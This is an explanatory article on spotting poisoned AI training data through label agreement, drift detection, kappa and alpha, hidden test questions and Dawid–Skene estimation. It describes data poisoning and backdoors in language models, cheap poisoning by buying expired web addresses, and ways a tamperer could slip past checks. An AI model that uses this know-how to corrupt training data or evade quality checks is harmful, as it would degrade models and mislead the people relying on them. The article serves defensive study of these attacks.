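# Label agreement and drift detection as signs of corrupted training data

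## How training data gets tampered with, and the two signs to watch

Label agreement and drift detection are two statistical methods for noticing that someone has corrupted the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so a person who can alter the examples can alter the behaviour. Researchers call this deliberate tampering data poisoning. A developer applies both methods to one source of data at a time, such as a person, a vendor, a website or another model. The developer measures agreement by comparing the source's answers with a second opinion, and detects drift by comparing what the source produces now with what it produced before.

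The volume and variety of modern training data make it impractical to inspect every example, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. Developers use statistics instead.

### Labels and the people who supply them

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" for an email or "fraudulent" for a card payment. Chatbots learn partly from labels that compare two responses. As Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) explain in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, a labeller reads a prompt and two candidate responses and records which response is better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one.

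Some labels come from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments. Others come from users who press a product's thumbs-up button, and sometimes one model labels data for another. Much of the skilled work goes through vendors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which recruit coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to write prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its outputs. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

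### Who could tamper

Anyone who publishes on the open web may contribute to a training set. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain asked website owners to plant corrupted data for AI companies' crawlers, the programs that automatically collect web pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's members reportedly work for major US AI companies. At launch, it was unclear how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could filter out the data.

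A labeller may tamper out of malice or for a bribe. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) assume a labeller who can set each preference label at will but cannot change the prompt or the two responses. They consider this arguably the most realistic attack on preference data.

A vendor can pass on corrupted data without meaning to if an intruder gets into its systems. Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach in April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The concern was stolen data, and Nolan reported no altered labels. Scale AI, another labelling vendor, left project files for Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone with the link, and some were editable, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google,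 xAI Confidential Files*. Someone who rewrites a project's instructions could change the work of every labeller who follows them.

An AI company's own employees can access the data after it arrives. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in three other countries, advises developers to protect data against insiders from the moment they receive it.

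### Label flipping, clean-label poisoning and backdoors

Label flipping replaces correct labels with wrong ones. Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, a legal commentary, gives the example of someone who marks fraudulent transactions "legitimate" in a payment company's data. The model learns to treat fraud as normal and may approve similar payments later. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an attacker may have to mislabel a large percentage of the data to degrade a model's overall performance, but may need only a few wrong labels to change its answer on a small number of chosen cases.

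In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, and the attacker does harm through the choice of examples or what they contain. NIST gives the example of malware detection. Attackers can submit files to the platforms where security companies share threats, and anti-virus tools then label those files. The attacker doesn't control the labels but influences what the detector learns by choosing the files. A second labeller would confirm every label, so the agreement rate would not change.

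A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first demonstration, which NIST dates to 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. Label flipping and clean-label poisoning are both ways to create a backdoor, so the categories overlap. Later researchers built backdoors using only correct labels, which typically takes more examples. The absolute number can still be small. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* cites a study in which 250 documents were enough for a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots.

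### Tampering, honest error and honest change

Data can also be wrong without anyone intending harm. Mondaq uses "poisoning" only for deliberate manipulation and treats stale, unrepresentative or badly labelled data as a quality failure, because the investigation, legal position and repair are different for each.

Labellers make honest mistakes when they misread the instructions or work too fast. On one project that Bianet describes, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the workforce tripled. Pressure like that could lower the accuracy of every labeller on a project in the same week. The resulting mistakes would probably do less damage than the same number of malicious labels. Yang and colleagues contrast the random errors of honest labellers with labels that an attacker selects and flips to steer the model towards a particular behaviour,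 a difference that a simple count of wrong labels doesn't capture.

Data can also change because the world changes, or because the systems that collect it do. The NSA gives innocent examples: a supplier switches from miles to kilometres, a new type of malware appears, or a merger alters who opens which files inside a company. It calls this data drift, as distinct from poisoning, and offers the rule of thumb that slow change is more likely to be innocent. However, a detector measures only the change. In the broader statistical sense, drift is any change over time in the distribution of a source's data (which values occur, and how often), whatever the cause.

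Both signals respond to tampering and to other causes. Agreement falls when a labeller flips answers or grows careless, or when only one of two labellers knows that the labelling rules have changed. Drift appears when a source starts to flip "yes" to "no", when it misunderstands a new instruction, or when the true answers themselves have shifted. An alarm from either method is a reason to investigate the source, but it doesn't show the cause.

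### Agreement and drift

To measure agreement, a developer takes a sample of the items a source has labelled and gives them to an independent labeller. The agreement rate is the share of these items on which the two labels match. The second labeller is independent only if their mistakes are unrelated to the source's. Two people who learned the same wrong rule from the same trainer will agree on the wrong answer. Because the labels are compared item by item, a third person can examine each example on which they differ.

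To detect drift, a developer compares a source's new output with a record of its earlier output, called the baseline. The comparison might cover the share of "yes" labels, the length of the texts or the mix of topics. This method needs no second labeller and works on material without labels, such as text from a website. But because the baseline comes from the same source, the comparison can't detect corruption that was there from the start.

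### Why hashes and signatures do not replace them

Security engineers already use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to protect files. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different code. A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The NSA recommends both for training data, along with a record of where each item came from and who changed it.

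Some public datasets are lists of web addresses. If an address's owner lets it lapse, whoever buys it next controls the content at that address. The NSA estimates that an effective attack on one such dataset, COYO-700M, could cost as little as $60. If the people who compiled the list stored a hash of every item at the start, a developer can discard any download that no longer matches.

A matching hash proves that the data has not changed since someone computed the hash, but it does not prove that the data was correct then. If a bribed labeller enters wrong answers before someone signs the file, the signature will still be valid. Content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, have the same limit. According to the definition that the NSA quotes, they give context about authenticity but do not by themselves establish that the content is true. Pages crawled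 from the open web usually have no trusted earlier version to hash.

Signatures make the statistical methods easier to use. An agreement rate or a baseline describes one source, so a developer has to know for certain which source supplied each label.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has 20 sources that each provide 1,000 yes/no labels a week. Half of the true answers are yes. Every honest labeller gets 10% of items wrong, independently of everyone else. Each week, independent labellers relabel 100 random items from each source without seeing the original answers, which makes 2,000 checks on 20,000 labels.

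An honest source and an honest checker match when both are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or when both are wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same. The expected agreement rate is therefore 82%, even without tampering. The number of matches also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.8, so an honest source will often score 78 one week and 86 another.

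The developer has to choose a score at which to raise an alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off at 74 matches or fewer. An honest source scores that low in about 3% of weeks, and each such week produces a false alarm. There are 20 sources, so if all of them are honest, at least one will set off the alarm in about 45% of weeks.

If one source flips 100 correct labels a week, its error rate rises from 10% to 20%, and its expected agreement rate falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. It then scores 74 or fewer, triggering an alarm, in about 54% of weeks. This 54% is the check's statistical power, the probability of an alarm when tampering of a given size is under way. The other 46% of weeks are missed detections. Power depends heavily on how many labels the source flips and where the developer sets the threshold.

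| Correct labels flipped per week (of 1,000) | Expected matches (of 100) | Chance of alarm at 74 or fewer | Chance of alarm at 70 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 3% (false alarm) | 0.2% (false alarm) |
| 50 | 78 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 74 | 54% | 21% |
| 200 | 66 | 97% | 83% |

Lowering the threshold from 74 to 70 cuts false alarms to about one week in 21 across all 20 sources, but the source that flips 100 labels then goes undetected about four weeks out of five. With 100 checks per source, no threshold both keeps false alarms rare and reliably catches that source. Doing both requires more checks, which take more resources.

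If one source flips 100 labels a week and the other 19 are honest, the developer can expect 0.54 true alarms and 0.56 false ones a week, even at the looser threshold. So an alarm is about as likely to fall on an honest source as on the guilty one.

In the same example, the share of "yes" labels is a drift signal. An honest source gives about 500 of them in a week, with a standard deviation of about 16. If a source changes 100 correct "yes" labels to "no", its count falls to about 400, too large a drop to plausibly be chance. If it flips 50 in each direction, the count stays at about 500 and only the agreement rate reveals the tampering. If the world changes so that 40% of the true answers are yes, an honest source's count drops to about 420 while its agreement rate stays at 82%. An honest source whose tired staff begin to err on 20% of items will average 74 matches and 500 "yes" labels, the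 same as the source that flips 50 each way.

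## Measuring agreement with independent labellers

In the running example, independent labellers recheck 100 random items from each source every week, and an honest source's labels match theirs on an average of 82 items. The amount of tampering this check can reveal depends on the sample's size and how the developer draws it.

### Drawing the sample

The developer should draw the sample only after the labels arrive. A source that knew in advance which items would be checked could label those correctly and flip the labels on any number of others without changing its 82% agreement rate. A fixed rule, such as checking every tenth item, has the same weakness once the source works it out.

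Some developers use software to flag probable labelling errors and have a checker review only those items. This finds more errors per check, but *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends random sampling for measuring quality, because checking only flagged items gives a biased error rate. It also recommends sampling whole sentences or images rather than single words or objects, since labels within one sentence or image often depend on each other.

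The checkers do not see the original labels, because people who see an earlier answer tend to accept it, which would raise the agreement rate of honest and dishonest sources alike. Mixing items from all 20 sources in one queue also helps, because if the checkers grow careless, agreement falls for every source in the same week and the developer knows to look at the checkers first.

### How many checks it takes

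Suppose a source flips a share f of its labels, choosing them at random. The labels it leaves alone still match the checker's 82% of the time. A flipped label matches only if the original would not have, which happens 18% of the time. The expected agreement rate is therefore:

(1 − f) × 0.82 + f × 0.18 = 0.82 − 0.64f

Agreement falls to 75.6% for a source that flips 10% of its labels at random. This is slightly higher than the 74% for a source that flips 100 correct labels, because random flips also correct some labels that were already wrong.

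The number of checks depends on how small a fall the developer wants to notice. Take a test that wrongly accuses an honest source 1% of the time and catches a tampering source 80% of the time. The test is one-sided, meaning that only low agreement raises the alarm. If p₀ is the honest agreement rate and p₁ is the rate under tampering, the usual approximation for the number of checks is:

n = [2.33 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

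The constants 2.33 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for a 1% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. For f = 5%, the formula gives about 1,500 checks, which takes 15 weeks at 100 checks a week. For f = 1%, it gives about 36,000 checks, or seven years.

| Share of labels flipped at random | Expected agreement | Checks needed | Time at 100 checks a week | Checks needed if checkers never err |
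|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.2% | 100 | 1 week | 45 |
| 10% | 75.6% | 385 | 4 weeks | 160 |
| 5% | 78.8% | 1,500 | 15 weeks | 610 |
| 1% | 81.4% | 36,000 | 7 years | 14,000 |

The formula squares the fall in agreement, so if a source flips half as many labels, catching it takes roughly four times as many checks. Even if the developer relabelled all 1,000 items every week, catching a source that flips 1% of its labels would take 36 weeks. That source flips only ten labels a week, but NIST notes that a few wrong labels can be enough to change a model's answer on a small number of chosen cases.

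Concentrated flipping is easier to find if the developer knows where to look. Suppose all ten flips fall on one topic that accounts for 50 of the week's items, so a fifth of its labels are flipped. Relabelling everything on that topic for two weeks, 100 checks in all, would catch the source 80% of the time. However, the developer would have to guess the topic, and every extra topic checked adds another chance of a false alarm.

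Few dataset builders do these calculations. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveys 591 publications that introduced text datasets. It covers 80 reported error rates, 64 of which came from checking only part of the data. The median sample was 200 items, and no publication gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The median error rate was 6%. If a sample of 200 has a 6% error rate, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%.

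Klie and colleagues propose acceptance sampling, in which the developer decides whether to accept or reject a batch without estimating its error rate. In one version, inspectors accept the batch if a first sample contains few errors, reject it if there are many, and draw a second sample only if the result falls in between. Acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees. The test in the table is already an accept-or-reject decision, so only stopping early could shorten it further. Even if that halved the 36,000 checks, the remaining ones would take three and a half years.

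More accurate checkers reduce the number of checks by at least as much. As the last column shows, checkers who never made a mistake would cut it by more than half. In practice, even careful inspectors may apply different standards. The builders of TACRED, a dataset for training models to recognise relations described in text, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Another team later inspected every item and found 23.9%. Chance can't explain the gap. If 23.9% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 errors, give or take about 7, and the builders found about 20. The two teams probably disagreed about what counts as an error, although *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* treats this case as an argument for larger samples.

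High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right. If a source and its checker mislabelled the same 10% of items in the same way, they would agree on every item despite those errors. Two language models that label the same data may well share mistakes like this.

### Kappa and alpha

Two people who labelled yes/no items by tossing coins would agree on half of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

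κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate, and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each labeller says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

When half the true answers are yes, an honest source and an honest checker each say yes half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. If only a tenth of the true answers are yes, each labeller says yes to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of items. Chance agreement rises to 0.18² + 0.82² = 0.70, and kappa drops to 0.39, even though the labellers are as accurate as before and still agree on 82% of items.

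Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two people judge ten items and agree on six. Of their 20 answers, 14 are "no" and 6 are "yes". If these answers were paired at random, the two people would disagree on 14 × 6 / 19 = 4.42 items on average. They disagreed on 4, so alpha is 1 − 4/4.42 = 0.095, barely better than chance. Alpha also allows for more than two labellers, ratings on a scale and missing labels, so it suits a developer whose checkers each see a different part of the data.

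When nearly all answers are the same, kappa can fall to zero even if the labellers rarely disagree. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the reported kappa was 0.00 both times. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa reached zero where one labeller gave the most common answer every time. Both papers also report Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient that stays high in such cases.

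However, a kappa of zero can also be a useful warning. If a tenth of the true answers are yes, a source that answers "no" to everything without reading is right 90% of the time, as often as an honest labeller. It also agrees with an honest checker on 82% of items, but its kappa is zero.

| Measure | Honest source, half of true answers yes | Honest source, a tenth yes | Source that always answers "no", a tenth yes |
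|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

In this case the agreement rate can't distinguish the honest source from the one that never reads, and Gwet's AC1 is higher for the source that never reads. Kappa and alpha do distinguish them, but both also fall when the true answers become more lopsided, even if nobody's work changes, so a developer who uses either should also track the share of "yes" labels.

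To detect tampering, it is more useful to compare a source's coefficients with the values an honest source would get on the same task than with published cut-offs. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* lists several cut-offs and describes them as arbitrary. The honest labellers in the running example have a kappa and an alpha of 0.64. On Landis and Koch's scale, that kappa is "substantial agreement", while Krippendorff regards labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable.

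### Hidden test questions

Random relabelling requires a new judgement for every check. Hidden test questions, also called gold questions, require fewer new judgements because the same questions can test all 20 sources. The developer mixes items whose answers it has already verified into the labelling work. Because the answer key contains no mistakes, an honest source scores 90% on average, and the smaller numbers in the last column of the sample-size table apply.

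*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 1,000 labels, that is about 32 questions. If eight wrong answers trigger an alarm, an honest source triggers it in about 1% of weeks, and a source that flips 10% of its labels at random triggers it in about 21%.

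Someone has to verify the answer to each test question, so the set tends to be small, and workers can learn to recognise it. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who pool information can identify likely test questions, even if the developer randomises them or generates them with a program. In experiments with data from a crowdsourcing platform, workers who were warned about likely test questions spent longer on them. They didn't neglect the other items, and the overall quality of their work rose.

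That result is reassuring about workers who want to do acceptable work and get paid. A source that wanted to corrupt the data could answer the test questions correctly and flip labels elsewhere, and it would score 90% however many labels it flipped. Random relabelling avoids this problem because the developer chooses which items to relabel after the source has answered.

Test questions also need a right answer, which many comparisons between chatbot responses lack. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to find comparisons whose answer is highly certain. Such questions can show whether a labeller is paying attention, but they probably reveal little about how the labeller handles comparisons without a clear answer. Labellers may also recognise them as tests more easily because their answers are obvious.

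### Comparing workers with their peers

A developer who already collects several labels per item can compare each worker with the others. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, did this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Eight workers labelled each Reddit post or comment as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. The researchers measured the share of labels that matched the majority, counting only posts on which at least five of the eight workers agreed. This share was 0.798 in a test batch with their chosen settings, but 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two full batches of 1,000 posts each.

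The researchers found that several prolific workers were labelling without reading, either at random or by a fixed strategy. All of them had passed the platform's screening, which required an approval rate of at least 98% over at least 1,000 tasks. Employers are often reluctant to reject bad work because workers can retaliate with bad reviews.

Rizoiu and colleagues then calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven, and flagged anyone below 0.25. After they removed the flagged workers' labels and collected new ones, agreement in the two batches rose to 0.87 and 0.91. For later batches, they admitted only workers who had provided at least 20 labels and matched the majority at least half the time.

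The gain was smaller than it appears from those figures, which leave out posts on which fewer than five workers agreed. The share of such posts grew from 28% to 34% in the first batch and from 57% to 68% in the second. Across all posts, agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.76 in the first batch and from 0.60 to 0.72 in the second. Some of that rise was automatic, because removing workers who disagree with the majority raises agreement with it even if the remaining labels are no more accurate.

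The threshold of 0.25 is also lenient. A worker who guessed evenly among three labels would match the majority about a third of the time and usually avoid being flagged. In the final dataset, 78% of posts were "neither", so a worker who always gave that answer would score roughly 0.78 and qualify for the later batches. The flagged workers, whom Rizoiu and colleagues call malicious, seem to have wanted to finish quickly rather than to corrupt the data. Deliberate tampering could be harder to detect. Only 4.5% of the posts were pro-Brexit, so a worker who changed all of those labels to "neither" would lower their agreement by less than five percentage points.

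### Honest disagreement

On some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, the majority's answer may not be the only right one. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which disagreement persisted as more people rated the same items. It also cites work showing that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive.

Suppose the source and the checkers in the running example belong to groups that hold opposite views on 20% of items. Everyone labels honestly but makes careless mistakes on 10% of items. The source and checkers then agree on 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 69.2% of items, the same rate as for a source that flips 20% of its labels at random. More checks would make the estimate of this rate more precise but would not distinguish the two cases.

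*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes two sources of disagreement besides the labellers' perspectives: problems with how the task was set up or carried out, such as unclear instructions, and ambiguity in the text. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. They divide labelling error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the labeller's stable tendencies and situational noise such as tiredness.

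Repeated labels help to show whether an error comes from the item, the labeller or the circumstances. If everyone gets an item wrong, it is probably hard. If one person gets it wrong every time and others don't, the cause probably lies with that person. If someone gives a different answer on the second attempt, the cause is probably the circumstances. Chew and colleagues also offer a way to assess whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several individual ones, which helps a developer decide whether to combine the labels. Their method doesn't reveal intent, so a labeller who consistently flips answers about one topic would look like one with a strong opinion on it.

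Situational noise can make agreement decline over time in a way that resembles the start of tampering. In NaijaSenti, a collection of posts labelled for sentiment, agreement visibly fell from batch to batch in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) notes that the original researchers did not investigate why, and cites other studies in which labellers did worse as sessions grew longer and more repetitive.

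Removing the labellers who disagree most can do harm. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three ways of filtering out spammers, workers who answer without doing the task, from the labels for fairly subjective questions. With most of the methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. Most spammers' answers were distributed much like those of good workers, and the few spammers the filters could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern. Spammers were often less random than honest workers, so the filters sometimes removed honest people with minority opinions. The filters worked best when they removed very few people.

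In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to separate spam from sincere differences between groups. Their statistical model allows each group of labellers to have its own correct answer to each item. The model assumes that a labeller either gives their group's answer or ignores the item and answers out of habit, and it estimates how likely each person is to do the latter. Labellers who disagree with the majority but agree with their own group therefore keep a high competence score, while those who disagree with their own group get a low one.

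The researchers simulated 150 labellers, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and collected five labels for each of 500 yes/no items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and methods that weight labellers by their estimated accuracy increasingly missed the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the labellers' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, one of the weighting methods.

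The simulated spammers answered at random, but a group of tamperers might not. If several labellers agreed on the same false answers, they could look like a group with its own view. NUTMEG requires each labeller's group as an input. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead infers the groups from who agrees with whom, which could put colluding labellers in a cluster of their own. Someone would still have to read that cluster's answers to judge whether they were sincere.

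### Agreement between websites

Text and images from the open web usually have no second labeller, but other websites can serve a similar purpose. Crawled data has no trusted curator to catch malicious edits, and the NSA considers developers' own judgements about which sites to trust ad hoc and insufficient. It advises developers to rely on consensus, for example by trusting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to corrupt many sites instead of one.

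Comparing captions across sites works only if the sites are independent. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of carrying a particular false caption. If three sites are independent, the chance that all three carry it is one in a million. If two of them copy everything from the third, the chance is still 1%.

Copying is common on the web. Two people who describe the same photograph rarely choose the same words, so an identical caption on 50 sites is probably one caption that 49 sites copied. Copies offer some protection, because an attacker who alters one page leaves earlier copies of it unchanged, but they don't help if the original was false. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could corrupt as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages shortly before the snapshots that people download are taken. A site that copied one of those pages before an editor corrected it would seem to confirm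 the false version.

Different web addresses may also have the same owner. The NSA estimates that an attacker can often buy enough expired addresses to poison a large web dataset for about $1,000. There is practically no chance that 20 independent sites would all carry the same false caption, but an attacker can put it on 20 sites by buying 20 addresses, for roughly 20 times the price of one. Developers should therefore count separate owners and origins, not addresses. Even then, a consensus rule excludes anything that only one site has published, including much original reporting and new research.

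## Estimating each source's reliability when the right answers are unknown

Rechecking 100 items per source each week requires labellers whom the developer already trusts. A developer without them can send each item to several sources and compare their labels. Rizoiu and colleagues did this by counting how often each worker matched the majority. But a plain majority vote gives a careless worker's label as much weight as a careful one's. Better methods estimate the right answers and the labellers' accuracy at the same time.

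Suppose each item in the running example goes to three of the 20 sources, chosen at random. The 20,000 weekly labels then cover about 6,670 items instead of 20,000, so the developer pays three times as much per item. But each label can be compared with two others, which gives each source 2,000 comparisons a week instead of 100.

### What three labellers reveal about one another

A single agreement rate isn't enough to tell a good labeller from a bad one. If two people agree on 82% of yes/no items, both may be right 90% of the time, or one may be perfect and the other right 82% of the time. Adding a third labeller makes it possible to tell these cases apart, provided that everyone's errors are independent.

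Let s be twice a labeller's accuracy minus one, so that someone who tosses coins has s = 0 and someone who is always right has s = 1. For any two labellers:

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = s₁ × s₂

Suppose A and B agree on 82% of items, and each agrees with C on 66%. Then the product of A's s and B's s is 0.64, and the product of either one's s and C's s is 0.32. Multiplying the two products that involve C and dividing by the third gives the square of C's s, which is 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.16. C's s is therefore 0.4, so C is right 70% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for A and B.

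0.16 also has a negative square root, −0.4, which corresponds to C being right 30% of the time and A and B only 10%. Both roots give the same agreement rates, so choosing between them requires information beyond the labels.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It gives each labeller a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true answer. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set out the version for yes/no labels, in which two numbers describe each labeller:

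- α is the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is yes.
- β is the probability of answering "no" when the truth is no.

Another number, p, is the share of items whose true answer is yes. The developer could calculate every α and β by counting if it knew the true answers, and it could calculate how likely each answer is if it knew every α and β. It knows neither, so it starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations, a procedure called expectation–maximisation.

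For the answers, the model calculates two products for each item:

Y = p × (α for each labeller who said yes) × (1 − α for each who said no)

N = (1 − p) × (β for each labeller who said no) × (1 − β for each who said yes)

The probability that the true answer is yes is Y / (Y + N). For the labellers, the model then treats these probabilities as fractional answers:

α = (sum of the probabilities on items the labeller marked yes) / (sum on all items they labelled)

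The formula for β is the same with "no" in place of "yes", and p becomes the average probability across all items. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The table shows a toy example with three labellers and five items. B skipped item 5, and A and C disagree on it, so a majority vote would be tied. The starting guess for each item is its share of "yes" labels.

| Item | A | B | C | Starting probability of yes | After one round | After two rounds | Final |
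|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.07 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | – | no | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.5. A said yes on items 1, 2 and 5, which account for 2.17 of that total, so A's α is 2.17 / 2.5 = 0.87. C said yes on items 1 and 4, which account for 1.33, so C's α is 0.53. The values of β are 0.67 for A and 0.73 for C.

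For item 5, Y is 0.5 × 0.87 × (1 − 0.53) = 0.20, and N is 0.5 × (1 − 0.67) × 0.73 = 0.12. The probability of yes rises from 0.50 to 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.62. This raises A's estimated accuracy in the next round, which raises the probability of yes for item 5 again. The model's final answer matches A's because A agreed with B on every item they shared, while C often disagreed with B.

A and B get perfect scores only because there are five items and nobody outvoted them. The estimates become useful once each labeller has answered dozens of items.

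If a labeller is equally accurate on both kinds of item, α and β are the same number, a. The model then amounts to a weighted vote in which that labeller's reliability weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

A result in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, implies that a labeller who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 70% of the time has 0.85, so the first outvotes two of the second. A labeller who answers by coin toss has a weight of zero. A labeller who is right less than 50% of the time has a negative weight, so the model counts their "yes" as evidence for "no". A source that flips every label is therefore as informative as an honest one, once the model has identified it.

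Using separate values for α and β accounts for sources that favor one answer. The source that answers "no" to everything, which kappa also detects, has α = 0 and β = 1. Its "no" multiplies both Y and N by 1, so it doesn't affect the answer.

### Ratings on a numerical scale

Some labels are numbers, such as a score from −100 to 100 for the emotion in a text. Methods called truth discovery apply the same idea to them. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe a widely used one called CRH, short for conflict resolution on heterogeneous data. All sources begin with equal weights, and CRH alternates between two updates:

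estimated value of an item = (sum of weight × rating) / (sum of weights)

weight of a source = ln(total distance of all sources / distance of this source)

A source's distance is the sum of the squared differences between its ratings and the current estimates. Suppose three sources have distances of 10, 10 and 80. Their weights are ln(100/10) = 2.30 for the first two and ln(100/80) = 0.22 for the third. If they rate an item 60, 62 and 90, the plain average is 70.7 and the weighted estimate is 62.3.

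Because this version adds up squared differences without dividing by the number of ratings, a source that rates fewer items tends to get a higher weight. A developer whose sources rate different numbers of items should use the average difference instead. The Gaussian truth model, which Fang and colleagues also tested, estimates a variance for each source and accounts for the number of ratings.

### Why honest labellers have to outweigh the rest

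Swapping every "yes" and "no" among the true answers, and replacing each labeller's accuracy with one minus that accuracy, leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, call this a label-flip symmetry and deal with it by starting the fit from the majority vote, which leads to the right solution as long as the majority is usually right.

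The method thus assumes that the honest labellers outweigh the others, and a bare majority of honest labellers may not be enough. Suppose nine of the 20 sources in the running example always give the wrong answer and the other 11 are right 90% of the time. The average label is then right 11 × 0.9 / 20 = 49.5% of the time, which is less than half because the honest sources sometimes make mistakes.

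In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) took two real datasets and added workers who always lied. Dawid–Skene and similar methods held up well at first, but their accuracy fell to zero once the liars passed 40% to 50% of the workforce. At that point the methods were getting every answer backwards, rating the liars as experts and the honest workers as liars.

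A developer can't detect this from the labels alone, because they fit equally well with the right and wrong answers swapped. A few verified answers would reveal it.

### Simulations with adversarial labellers

When honest labellers outweigh the rest, estimating each labeller's accuracy gives better answers than counting votes. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated 12 people labelling 1,500 yes/no items. Five were experts who were right 85% to 97% of the time, five were mediocre at 58% to 72%, and two were adversaries at 35% to 50%. Each item received three, five or seven labels. Estimating accuracy with Dawid–Skene recovered the true answers six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. With three labels per item, majority vote was wrong on about a fifth of the items.

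Beskorovainyi also trained text classifiers on the combined labels and tested them on correct ones. The table gives F1 scores for the most accurate type of classifier. These scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The same classifier scored 0.997 when trained only on correct labels.

| Labels per item | Majority vote | Weights that rise and fall with each vote | Dawid–Skene |
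|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| 7 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

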